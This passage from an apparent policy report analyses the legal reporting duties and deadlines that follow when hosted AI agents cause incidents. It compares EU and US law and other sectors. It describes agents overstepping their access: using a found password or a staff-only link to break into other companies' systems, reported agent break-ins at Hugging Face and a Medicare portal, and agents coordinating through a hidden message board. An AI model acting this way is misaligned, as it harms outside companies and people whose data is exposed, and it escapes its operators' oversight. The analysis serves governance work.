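The Act may, however, cover a hosted agent if the provider also supplies an app. It covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had others design, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the example of an installed component that works only with the vendor's cloud service, in which case the Act may cover both. If the bookkeeping provider gave customers a desktop program that collected invoices and sent them to the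 hosted agent, the Act might well cover the agent itself.

Even then, the agent's misconduct might not be reportable. SpringLex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) treats an incident as severe if it weakens the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or leads to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. A supplier whose server the agent enters is usually not a user of the product. Harm to outsiders does count for an actively exploited vulnerability, which the recitals describe as a flaw that a malicious actor has used. This description could cover a criminal hijacking the agent through a forged invoice. It fits much less well if the agent broke in because it lacked a file, since nobody attacked the product.

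A manufacturer that can't classify an event may report it voluntarily, which Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes as worthwhile in uncertain cases. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it fails to do so in time, the response team may inform them.

### Breach laws and investor disclosure in the United States

All 50 states have laws that require companies to tell people about breaches of certain kinds of personal information, according to CNA. Some also require companies to notify a regulator. The laws typically cover a name combined with an identifier such as a Social Security or bank account number, so they often would not cover a list of names and job titles. The owner of the data normally notifies the people affected, and a company that stores data for the owner must tell the owner. New York and California now give companies 30 days to notify individuals.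 The United States has no comprehensive federal breach law, but federal statutes add duties in health care and finance.

A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. A provider whose agent breaks into another company's server might therefore have nothing to disclose under this rule, even when the other company does.

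A further federal duty is still incomplete. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. CISA, the federal cyber security agency, published a draft rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. CIRCIA is not among the existing duties that CNA outlined in September 2026.

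### A leaked credential and 40,000 records

Suppose a customer's bookkeeping agent can't find a delivery note. It finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's database and reads the records of 40,000 people. The provider detects this at 09:00 on Monday and tells the customer at 10:00. All three companies are in the EU, and the provider is large enough for NIS2. The table assumes that the provider is reasonably certain of the facts at 09:00. If it needed until 13:00 to check them, its own deadlines would be four hours later.

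| Who tells whom | By when | What is uncertain | If the agent read only non-personal files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider tells customer (GDPR) | Without undue delay, so in practice on Monday | Whether the provider was handling these records for the customer | Falls away |
| Customer tells data protection authority (GDPR) | Thursday 10:00 | Whether the customer is a controller of records it never asked for | Falls away |
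| Supplier tells data protection authority (GDPR) | 72 hours after the supplier becomes aware | Whether anyone tells the supplier | Falls away |
| Supplier tells the 40,000 people (GDPR) | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | What the records contain | Falls away |
| Provider tells cyber security authority (NIS2) | Tuesday 09:00, then Thursday 09:00, with a final report about a month later | Whether the incident is significant | Remains, with the same doubt |
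| Provider tells response team and ENISA (Cyber Resilience Act) | Tuesday 09:00, then Thursday 09:00 | Whether the agent comes with installed software, and whether an attacker exploited a flaw in it | Remains, with the same doubt |
| Provider or customer tells supplier | No deadline in these laws | Whether a court would expect a warning anyway | Still no deadline |

The supplier has the clearest duties, because it is the controller of the records and someone gained unauthorised access to them. But its 72-hour period for notifying its authority starts only when it knows of the access. If the provider calls at 11:00 on Monday and the supplier confirms the access at 17:00, the deadline is 17:00 on Thursday. If nobody calls and the supplier overlooks the login, none of its deadlines starts.

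The provider's position under the GDPR is harder to determine. It can argue that it was a processor only for the customer's data and that the breach happened at the supplier. The customer could reply that the records entered a session run on its behalf, so the provider owed the customer notice. An authority might also treat the provider as a controller if the agent acted outside the customer's instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing, in breach of the GDPR, counts as a controller for that processing. It is unclear, however, whether an agent's unplanned act is a decision by the company that runs it.

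If the provider or the customer were a controller of the records, it might also have to inform the 40,000 people directly. Its only contact details for them might be in the records that the agent should not have read. Using those details would mean processing the same data again, so it would be safer to notify people through the supplier.

The provider's own loss may be well under NIS2's €500,000 threshold, and the supplier's loss does not count towards it. If so, the duty to report depends on whether the records were data "related to the provision of" the provider's service, and whether anyone suspects malice. The provider has a fairly strong reason to report if a criminal controlled the customer's account, but the regulation is unclear if the agent used the password on its own initiative. An early warning by Tuesday morning would be prudent in either case, since the provider can correct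 it later.

If the 40,000 people lived in the United States, the supplier would have to check the law of each state where they lived. A listed supplier would also have to decide whether the breach was material to investors.

### When the agent read only business files

If the agent had instead opened only price lists and engineering drawings, the duties under the GDPR and state breach laws would not apply. NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the SEC rule do not depend on personal data, so they could still apply, subject to the same doubts. The supplier may have suffered more harm than in the first version, because a competitor could use the drawings for years.

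The trade secrets threshold would not help the supplier, because it covers only secrets of the company that has to report. The supplier's drawings would therefore not count for the provider that runs the agent. The provider should also check that the files contain no personal data. A price list with the names and telephone numbers of sales staff contains personal data, though the risk to those people may be too low to require a notification.

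### The company that nobody has to tell

In both versions, the provider may know by Monday morning that an intruder's password still works on the supplier's server, but no notification law clearly requires it to tell the supplier. The supplier has no contract with the provider, and it is not a recipient of the provider's service, a user of its product or a person whose data leaked. An authority might warn the supplier, but only if it has received a report and has time to act on it.

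Under these laws, notice goes to people and organisations that already have a relationship with the company that had the incident. This works when a company loses its own customers' data, because the company that detects the breach usually knows whom to notify. But an agent can harm a company that has no relationship with the agent's provider, and the provider may have the only record of how the agent got in.

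General law puts some indirect pressure on providers to warn those affected. A victim might sue for losses that an early warning would have prevented, but it would first have to find out what happened and whom to sue. CNA notes that in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their AI systems, including by concealing known weaknesses. That power concerns what a company tells the public and would not ensure a prompt call to the supplier.

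Neither the risk of appearing to admit fault nor a contractual duty to keep the customer's affairs confidential justifies much delay in notifying the supplier. The provider can state in the notice that it does not admit liability, and it can identify the affected server and password without naming the customer. It has a better reason to wait if the police ask it to, or if an attacker appears to control the supplier's account. In the second case, it should use another channel.

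### What the contracts promise

Customers have more protection than outsiders because they can rely on a contract. As of 2025, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft all promised in their standard data processing terms to give notice of security incidents without undue delay, and Google and Microsoft added the word "promptly". OpenAI promised its business customers notice of personal data breaches without undue delay. None of these terms set a deadline in hours, so they added little to what the GDPR already required of a processor. They mainly benefited customers or data outside the GDPR's scope.

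The definitions matter more than the deadlines. Amazon and Google promised to notify a customer if a breach of their own security affected the customer's data. Microsoft's definition covered customer and personal data while Microsoft was processing them. In the worked example, nobody had breached the provider's security, and the customer had lost no data. Under terms like Amazon's or Google's, the provider could conclude that it owed the customer no notice, even though the customer might soon face a claim from its supplier.

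The cloud companies also said that a notice was not an admission of fault, and they made customers responsible for keeping their own contact details current. Notices commonly go to the account's administrator, who in a small firm may be a former employee or the person who pays the subscription.

A longer supply chain can add delay. If a developer discovers a fault in its model, it tells the provider that rents the model, and the provider then tells its customers. If each company takes two days, the customer with the invoices learns of the fault on the fourth day. A six-person firm will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, but a customer with bargaining power could ask for a fixed deadline for notice, such as 24 hours, and for notice whenever an agent exceeds its permissions or enters a system the customer did not approve. It could also agree in advance that the provider may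 warn affected outsiders directly.

### How to give notice

A notice should go to someone who can act on it. Many companies publish a security contact on their website, often in a standard file called security.txt, and internet address registries list contacts for abuse reports. The provider should also telephone if the access may still be open. It should not rely on a general enquiries address, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. A warning from an unknown company that asks for a password change looks much like fraud, so the notice should name a person the recipient can reach through the provider's published switchboard number.

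Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic compliance task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The provider could also use this inventory to identify whom to notify. The inventory cannot include systems that the agent reached without permission, so for those the provider has to use the addresses in the trace.

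A useful first notice to the supplier in the example would include the times of the first and last access in UTC, the source addresses, the database, and the account whose password the agent used. The provider would also say whether the agent changed or created anything, whether it has stopped the agent, and where copies of the records are now. It would ask the supplier to cancel the password and keep its server logs. The provider should identify the password by the account name rather than send it in full, since the email could leak too. It should also isolate its copy of the records rather than delete it immediately, because the supplier may need to find out exactly what the agent read.

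Much of this information will be incomplete on Monday morning, and European law allows for that. The Greek data protection authority's (HDPA) *Notification of data breaches* explains what a notification must contain, such as the nature and scope of the breach, its causes and the measures taken, but also provides for notifications before all of this is available. The 24-hour warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act follow the same approach. A provider can also notify affected companies before it has all the facts, marking each point as confirmed, suspected or unknown. For example, the trace might confirm that the agent logged in at 02:14, but if the agent claims to have copied the whole database, the provider should mark that as suspected until someone has checked it.

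The provider can first send the supplier the information needed to shut off the access, and give the number of records only after counting them. If it reports 40,000 records on Monday and corrects that to 400 on Wednesday, the supplier may already have alarmed its customers needlessly.

The provider should also record when it received the first alert, when it became reasonably certain and when it told each party. According to Orrick, Commission guidance applies broadly the same test of awareness to the Cyber Resilience Act as to NIS2 and the GDPR. The new reporting platform does not record when a company became aware, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so the company has to prove it from its own records. Brömme proposes storing digital fingerprints of key records outside the systems that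 agents can reach, so that an investigator could detect later changes. The fingerprints would not show whether the original entry was true, but they would make it harder for an agent or employee to alter the time of the first alert unnoticed.

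## How do other sectors set their reporting deadlines?

Federal agencies in the United States require aircraft operators to report accidents immediately, nuclear plants to report incidents within one to eight hours, banks within 36 hours, and medical device makers usually within 30 days. Deadlines tend to be short where the agency can still limit the damage or secure evidence, and longer where the report has to include the results of an investigation.

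*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable |
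| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | A hazard, a hazardous situation, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

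The length of the deadline depends on several of the seven, though it is not one of them. A company that risks a fine has a reason to check every fact before it reports, while a pilot reporting a near miss in confidence can write the same evening. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Their study shows which designs exist but not how often each succeeds, because they deliberately selected systems from industries with well-developed reporting.

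### Banks: 36 hours from a decision

Three federal bank regulators, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, set the 36-hour deadline in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). Banks have had to comply since May 2022. A bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is an event that has actually harmed a computer system or its data, and that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services, a major business line or operations vital to financial stability. The cause doesn't matter, so a failed software upgrade that locks out customers counts just as an attack does.

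The notification period starts when a bank determines that an incident qualifies, not when it receives the first alert. The regulators originally proposed starting it when a bank "believed in good faith" that an incident qualified, but commenters found this too subjective. The regulators expect a bank to take a reasonable time to decide. If a monitor raises an alert at 18:00 on Friday and staff determine at noon on Saturday that the incident qualifies, the notice is due by the end of Sunday, 54 hours after the alert.

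Several commenters asked for 72 hours, to match the GDPR and New York's rules for financial companies. One wanted five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The regulators kept the 36-hour deadline because the notice is simple. A bank can give it by phone or email and has to state only that a notification incident has occurred. The regulators want to know early because depositors may lose confidence in a bank that cannot make its payments and quickly withdraw their money. Early notices also let the regulators see whether several banks have the same problem and warn others.

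The notice goes to the bank's supervisors or another contact the regulator has named, who can help the bank get technical assistance through the US Treasury. The regulators' confidentiality rules protect the notice, although the regulators decide freedom of information requests case by case. A bank that reports by mistake can correct its notice and will generally face no action. In a 2023 review of how the Federal Reserve handles cyber incidents, its Office of Inspector General recommended that key staff complete training once the Fed had updated its response playbook.

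The rule also applies to banks' outside service providers. Once a provider determines that an incident has materially disrupted its service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to, it must tell each affected bank as soon as possible. It contacts a person the bank has named or, failing that, the bank's chief executive and chief information officer. The bank, not the provider, is responsible for judging how serious the incident is for the bank and notifying its regulator if necessary. Some commenters wanted to leave these notices to contracts, but the regulators wanted a consistent, enforceable duty.

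This division of work would partly suit hosted agents, because the provider of a bookkeeping agent knows when its agents have stopped working or misread invoices, and the customer knows which payments matter. A company that runs agents for a bank may already have this duty if its services fall under the Bank Service Company Act. But the threshold is based on disruption, and a misbehaving agent often keeps working. An agent that copies a supplier's price list and then keeps processing invoices disrupts neither the provider nor the customer. A four-hour threshold also suits outages better than intrusions, since in the GTG-1002 campaign Claude could enter and explore a network in that time.

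### Nuclear plants: one, four or eight hours

*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the shortest fixed deadlines. The table lists the main events in each tier.

| Deadline | Main events |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the plant notifies state or local agencies, and within one hour of declaring an emergency | Any class of emergency in the plant's emergency plan |
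| One hour | A permitted departure from the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits |
| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the specifications require; an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor; a planned press release about a safety event |
| Eight hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its safety barriers; a fault that could have prevented a safety system from working; the transfer of a contaminated person to a hospital |

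*Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), revised the reporting rule to remove reports on events of little safety significance. In proposing the changes, the NRC explained that it was matching reporting times to its need to act promptly. It kept the one-hour limit for emergencies and proposed extending the limit for some faults in safety systems from four hours to eight. The NRC also needs timely, accurate information when an event worries the public, which helps explain why a planned press release triggers a four-hour reporting deadline.

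For reactor events short of an emergency, the reporting period generally starts when the event happens. This works because instruments and operators monitor a reactor continuously and can observe many of the listed events, such as a shutdown. The plant must also report an event it discovers later, if the event happened within the previous three years.

The first call can be brief. The plant must identify the emergency class or the tier that applies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for further details. An NRC notice from 1980 already described a duty officer available 24 hours a day. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* describes optional worksheets that show plants the order of the questions so that staff can prepare their answers. In more serious emergency classes, the plant must also activate a live data link to the NRC within an hour.

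After its first report, the plant must immediately report any worsening conditions, whether its countermeasures are working, and any "plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a communication line open if the NRC asks. For many events, the NRC also requires a written report within 60 days, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

The duty to report behaviour that nobody understands is relevant to agents. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not recognise its significance. A company with such a duty could not justify silence by saying it had not yet classified what it saw. At a nuclear plant, however, this duty applies only during an event the plant has already reported. If it applied generally to providers of hosted agents, it could produce an enormous number of reports, because agents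 often do puzzling but harmless things.

The nuclear rule also treats tests more precisely than the EU AI Act does. A plant need not report the activation of a safety system if it was part of a planned sequence during a test, but it must report an unplanned activation even if a test was under way. Similar wording in a law on agents would exempt simulated break-ins that a developer had planned, but would still require a report if an agent left the test and entered a real company's servers.

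The tiers are harder to apply to agents because they depend on technical specifications for each plant, and agents have no equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard system for classifying AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how companies rank them. One provider might treat an agent's use of a stolen password as an emergency and another as a failed task. If the deadline depended on that ranking, the second provider would have more time to report the same act.

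### Medical devices: 30 days, or five working days

Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event.

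The deadline shortens to five working days if an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports in writing. In the first case, the five days start when a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone whose job is to handle incident reports, learns that such action is necessary. They may learn this from an analysis of trends across many events, none of which seemed urgent alone.

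The first report must contain much more than a bank's notice. The manufacturer must describe the patient, the event and the device, and give the results of its own evaluation, as far as it can reasonably obtain this information. It may have to contact the hospital or examine the returned device, which helps explain the longer deadline. If it learns more later, it sends a supplement. FDA staff use the reports to look for patterns and can ask the manufacturer for more information. Separately, hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer if they know who it is.

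Of the four sectors, medical devices come closest to the problem of one model fault in many sessions, because thousands of patients can have devices with the same faulty design, just as thousands of firms can use agents that run on the same model. The malfunction test could also capture agents' near misses. For example, if a bookkeeping agent sent the same €4,000 payment twice and the bank rejected the second request, a recurrence at a bank that missed the duplicate would cost the customer money.

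A device maker can check a suspected malfunction against the device's specifications. The provider of a general-purpose agent often has no comparable description of correct behaviour, because customers give the agent tasks the provider did not foresee. For example, customers might disagree about whether an agent that searched old emails for a password had malfunctioned or shown initiative.

The FDA's deadlines also reflect how long it takes to repair physical products. A manufacturer may need weeks to replace a faulty part in hospitals across the country, so a warning after five working days can still protect patients. The provider of a hosted agent can change or stop every session from one place, often within minutes. After five working days, the provider would probably have fixed the fault already, but affected third parties might still have open accounts or stolen files to deal with.

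### Aviation: an immediate call and a confidential report

Under Part 830 of Title 49 of the federal regulations, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, immediately and by the fastest means available. The operator identifies the aircraft and pilot, gives the time, place, and number of people killed or seriously injured, and describes what happened as far as it knows. After an accident, it has ten days to send a written report.

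Prompt notice helps the NTSB secure evidence. Rain, rescue work or efforts to reopen a runway can destroy it within hours, so the operator must also preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the NTSB takes over. The equivalent evidence for a hosted agent would be the trace and the contents of the temporary machine. Immediate notice would protect this evidence only if it came with a duty to preserve it, because the machine might already be erased when an investigator arrived the next morning.

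Wei and Heim point out that the NTSB has no regulatory powers and lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations. Companies cooperate partly to gain access to the findings.

Near misses go through a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can file reports, and NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days, if the pilot has committed no other violation in the previous five years, though the FAA can still record the violation. Because this protection depends on meeting the deadline, pilots have a personal reason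 to report on time.

According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. They say it succeeded because names are removed from reports, people who report are protected from penalties, NASA is independent of the regulator, and the FAA involved the industry early.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, again with NASA as the operator, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered the system ineffective. AI companies may be similarly reluctant, since they compete closely and already disclose little about their models. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

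Confidentiality would also be hard to maintain. Thousands of pilots have similar near misses, so a report without names rarely identifies anyone. But only a few companies run agents at the largest scale, so anyone who read that 1,200 agents had used a package service as a message board would probably have guessed the company quickly. A confidential channel might still have helped an individual engineer, such as one of the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May. Protecting that engineer would not require protecting the company, and a confidential report could not replace a warning to Hugging Face.

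### Four clocks applied to the Hugging Face break-in

A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length in hours. The table applies each sector's timing rules to OpenAI's part in the break-in at Hugging Face, assuming the event was reportable.

| Timing | Start in OpenAI's case | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: immediately after the event | 11 July, when an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July |
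| Nuclear: eight hours after the event | The same command | Late on 11 July or early on 12 July |
| Banking: 36 hours after determination | 20 July, when responders made the connection | 21 or 22 July |
| Devices: five working days after awareness that a remedy is necessary | 20 July | 27 July |
| Devices: 30 days after any employee becomes aware | 27 June, if that day's alert revealed a reportable malfunction; otherwise 20 July | 27 July or 19 August |

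A deadline that runs from the event would have passed more than a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Such a rule gives providers a strong reason to monitor, because not knowing about an incident does not postpone the deadline. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and the rule would penalise careful and negligent providers alike.

OpenAI would have met the banking deadline, since it disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. But its staff had observed disallowed internet access 55 days before Hugging Face received its notice. A deadline that runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred does not count that period. The bank rule also does not require banks to keep records of their notices, so a regulator may find it hard to establish how long a bank took to reach its determination.

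The device rule keeps slow internal decisions from delaying the deadline by treating the manufacturer as aware once any employee is. Under a similar rule, it would not have mattered what OpenAI's leaders knew of the message board, because the responders of 27 June had described it. But if the same starting point came with a 36-hour deadline, a provider might have to report on the basis of one engineer's half-understood alert. Requiring only a very simple first notice and tolerating mistakes, as in banking, would reduce that burden.

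Almost all of these reports go to public agencies, and Hugging Face would not have received any of them. In a nuclear emergency, the plant notifies the state or local authorities, who are responsible for the people nearby, before it calls the NRC. The plant knows in advance whom to notify, but the provider of a hosted agent has to examine the trace before it knows whom the agent has affected.

### One fault in many sessions

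Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. Suppose a model update causes the bookkeeping agent to double-pay freight charges for 2,000 customers in one morning. If the provider had to file a report for each customer, as a device maker does for each event, the authority would receive 2,000 reports on one fault. At ten minutes each, its staff would need about 333 hours to read them. A single report would be easier to handle but might not show that some customers lost €20 and others €20,000.

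Under the banking rule, the provider would notify the 2,000 affected customers, and each would decide whether its own loss was serious enough to report. This keeps minor cases away from the authority. But if every customer finds its own loss too small, nobody has to report the fault, even though the total might be large. Only the provider could add up the losses, and the banking rule does not require it to.

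Bank regulators also decided not to make service providers notify every customer. Some commenters had warned that unaffected customers would ask questions and take up the time of staff handling the incident. A provider of hosted agents can avoid notifying everyone if it has kept its traces and can search them for the sessions with the fault. If it has deleted the traces, it must either notify every customer or guess which ones were affected.

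People will often notice a fault before the provider's monitors do. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them. The share may differ for agents, but the finding suggests that a provider should treat a customer's complaint as a possible start of the reporting period, even when its own monitors have raised no alert.

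### How many incidents go unreported?

The share of incidents that gets reported varies greatly between sectors. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. Similarly, a study in an emergency department found that staff identified most new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

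Consumers seldom report product problems to the authorities. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If customers of AI agents behave similarly, most complaints will go to the provider. An authority would then depend on the provider to pass them on, even when a complaint reveals the provider's own mistake.

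Vague definitions also let companies stay silent. When American car makers faced unclear rules on which defect documents to hand over, some denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

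A provider could exploit similar gaps in a duty for hosted agents. If the law covered only "unauthorised access", for example, the provider might argue that an agent's access was authorised because the password it found was valid.

### When are there too many reports?

Near misses are far more common than harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, an authority that received 100 reports of harm a year could also receive up to 30,000 near-miss reports. This helps explain why near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, while mandatory rules mostly cover severe harm.

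The bank regulators tried to limit the number of notices by narrowing the proposed definition of an incident from events that "could" disrupt a bank to those "reasonably likely to" do so. From supervisory records and banks' reports of suspicious activity, they estimated that about 150 incidents a year would qualify, though they conceded that this might be too high or too low. They supervise about 5,000 deposit-taking institutions, so the estimate works out to roughly one notice a year for every 33 of them. They also estimated that each notice would cost no more than $600, even with labor at $200 an hour.

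The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent more than two decades reducing the reports it requires. According to its *Agency information collection activities*, the 2000 rule was expected to cut telephone reports from 1,400 to 1,220 a year and written reports from 1,400 to 1,130, a fall of about 16% overall. Staff also proposed extending the deadlines for stored nuclear fuel from four hours to eight for the first report and from 30 days to 60 for the written one (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003).

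In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abolish immediate notices for everything short of an emergency. According to an NRC summary, industry commenters expected no harm to their organisations because they learned mainly from the later written reports and other sources. NRC staff warned in a paper that dropping some notices could unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of significant events and make those events less visible to the public. The NRC (2022) then recommended removing six of the requirements and keeping most of the rest. As of 9 July 2026, the regulation still contained all three tiers.

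The industry's argument has some force for plants, because a detailed written report follows many of the telephone calls. It is weaker for hosted agents, because a later report cannot help a company lock out an agent that is still in its systems.

### Do reports lead to fixes?

The best figure on the effect of reporting duties comes from data breaches. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many victims never complain. The duty could also lead to enforcement, so the result is weak evidence about voluntary reports of near misses.

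The evidence for aviation's voluntary reporting system consists mainly of the hazards it has revealed and the warnings NASA has issued. These show that people read the reports and learn from them, but not how many accidents the system has prevented, because airlines also improved their aircraft, training and air traffic control over the same decades.

Large numbers of reports are not a sign of success either. One analysis estimates that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database under mandatory rules. A mandate can therefore give a regulator most of its information, but a report improves a device only if someone investigates it and changes the design. Wei and Heim consider such follow-up work immature in AI. Existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information an investigator would need, and their main contributors come from civil society, not from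 the companies that hold the records.

Kesari's figures measure the effect of requiring reports, not of shortening the deadline. A legislator choosing between a 36-hour and a 72-hour deadline for hosted agents would have to consider what the recipient could do with the extra 36 hours. An affected company could change a stolen password in that time, but an authority that only compiles annual statistics would gain nothing from the earlier report.

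## What should a reporting duty written for hosted agents contain?

An early report helps only if the company that has the facts must send it and the recipient can act on it. By December 2026 Australia had accepted a plan for AI incident reporting, and members of Congress and Anthropic had drafted proposals for the United States. These proposals would cover many incidents that enacted laws miss. But all of them place the duty on developers of the most powerful models, so a small provider that runs agents on a rented model would usually not have to report.

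### The proposals in December 2026

After OpenAI's agents reached the Medicare portal, the Australian government commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it did not publish the findings behind them. Under Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents. Under Recommendation 4, it would explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

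Some news reports were firmer than the recommendation. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government did announce the same day that it would legislate a duty to notify it of incidents "rapidly", and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. But there is no draft law yet, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out, and the government has not defined "frontier AI company", "incident" or "rapidly".

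Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It resembles the laws of California, New York and Illinois but drops some of their conditions. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the House had not passed it. Trahan is rewriting the bill to widen incident reporting, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). She published an outline on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

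Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is older and broader, covering dangerous capabilities and some near misses as well as misconduct. Moran introduced it on 25 June, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes his aim of giving the government "the information needed to act quickly". It had not become law by the end of November.

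Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Its summary of the bill mentions a duty to report major safety incidents but no deadline for developers and no fines.

| Proposal | Who would report | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's plan | Frontier AI companies | Incidents, which may include misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents | "Rapidly" | Australian government | "Significant penalties"; criminal offences under study |
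| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Commerce Department and any state attorney general who opts in; law enforcement for imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Attempts to evade control; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days; less for an imminent or ongoing risk | Commerce Department | $2 million per violation per day |
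| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Major safety incidents | 72 hours, for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | Commerce Department | — |

The American bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses and want AI rules, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and favours self-policing, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

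### An invented incident

To compare the choices, suppose a small provider's bookkeeping agent has to resolve a duplicate €180 freight charge for a customer. In the customer's mailbox, it finds a link that the carrier meant for its own staff. At 02:10 on Tuesday, the agent uses the link to enter the carrier's billing system, creates a helper to compare charges, opens the accounts of 60 other companies, and issues the customer a €180 credit note. It saves the link to memory under "freight disputes".

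A monitor raises an alert at 02:41. The night engineer assumes that the carrier has a new portal and dismisses the alert at 02:50. The agent uses the link again on Wednesday night. On Friday at 15:00, a colleague reviewing dismissed alerts notices that the link was for staff, and at 17:00 the customer confirms that it never had such access.

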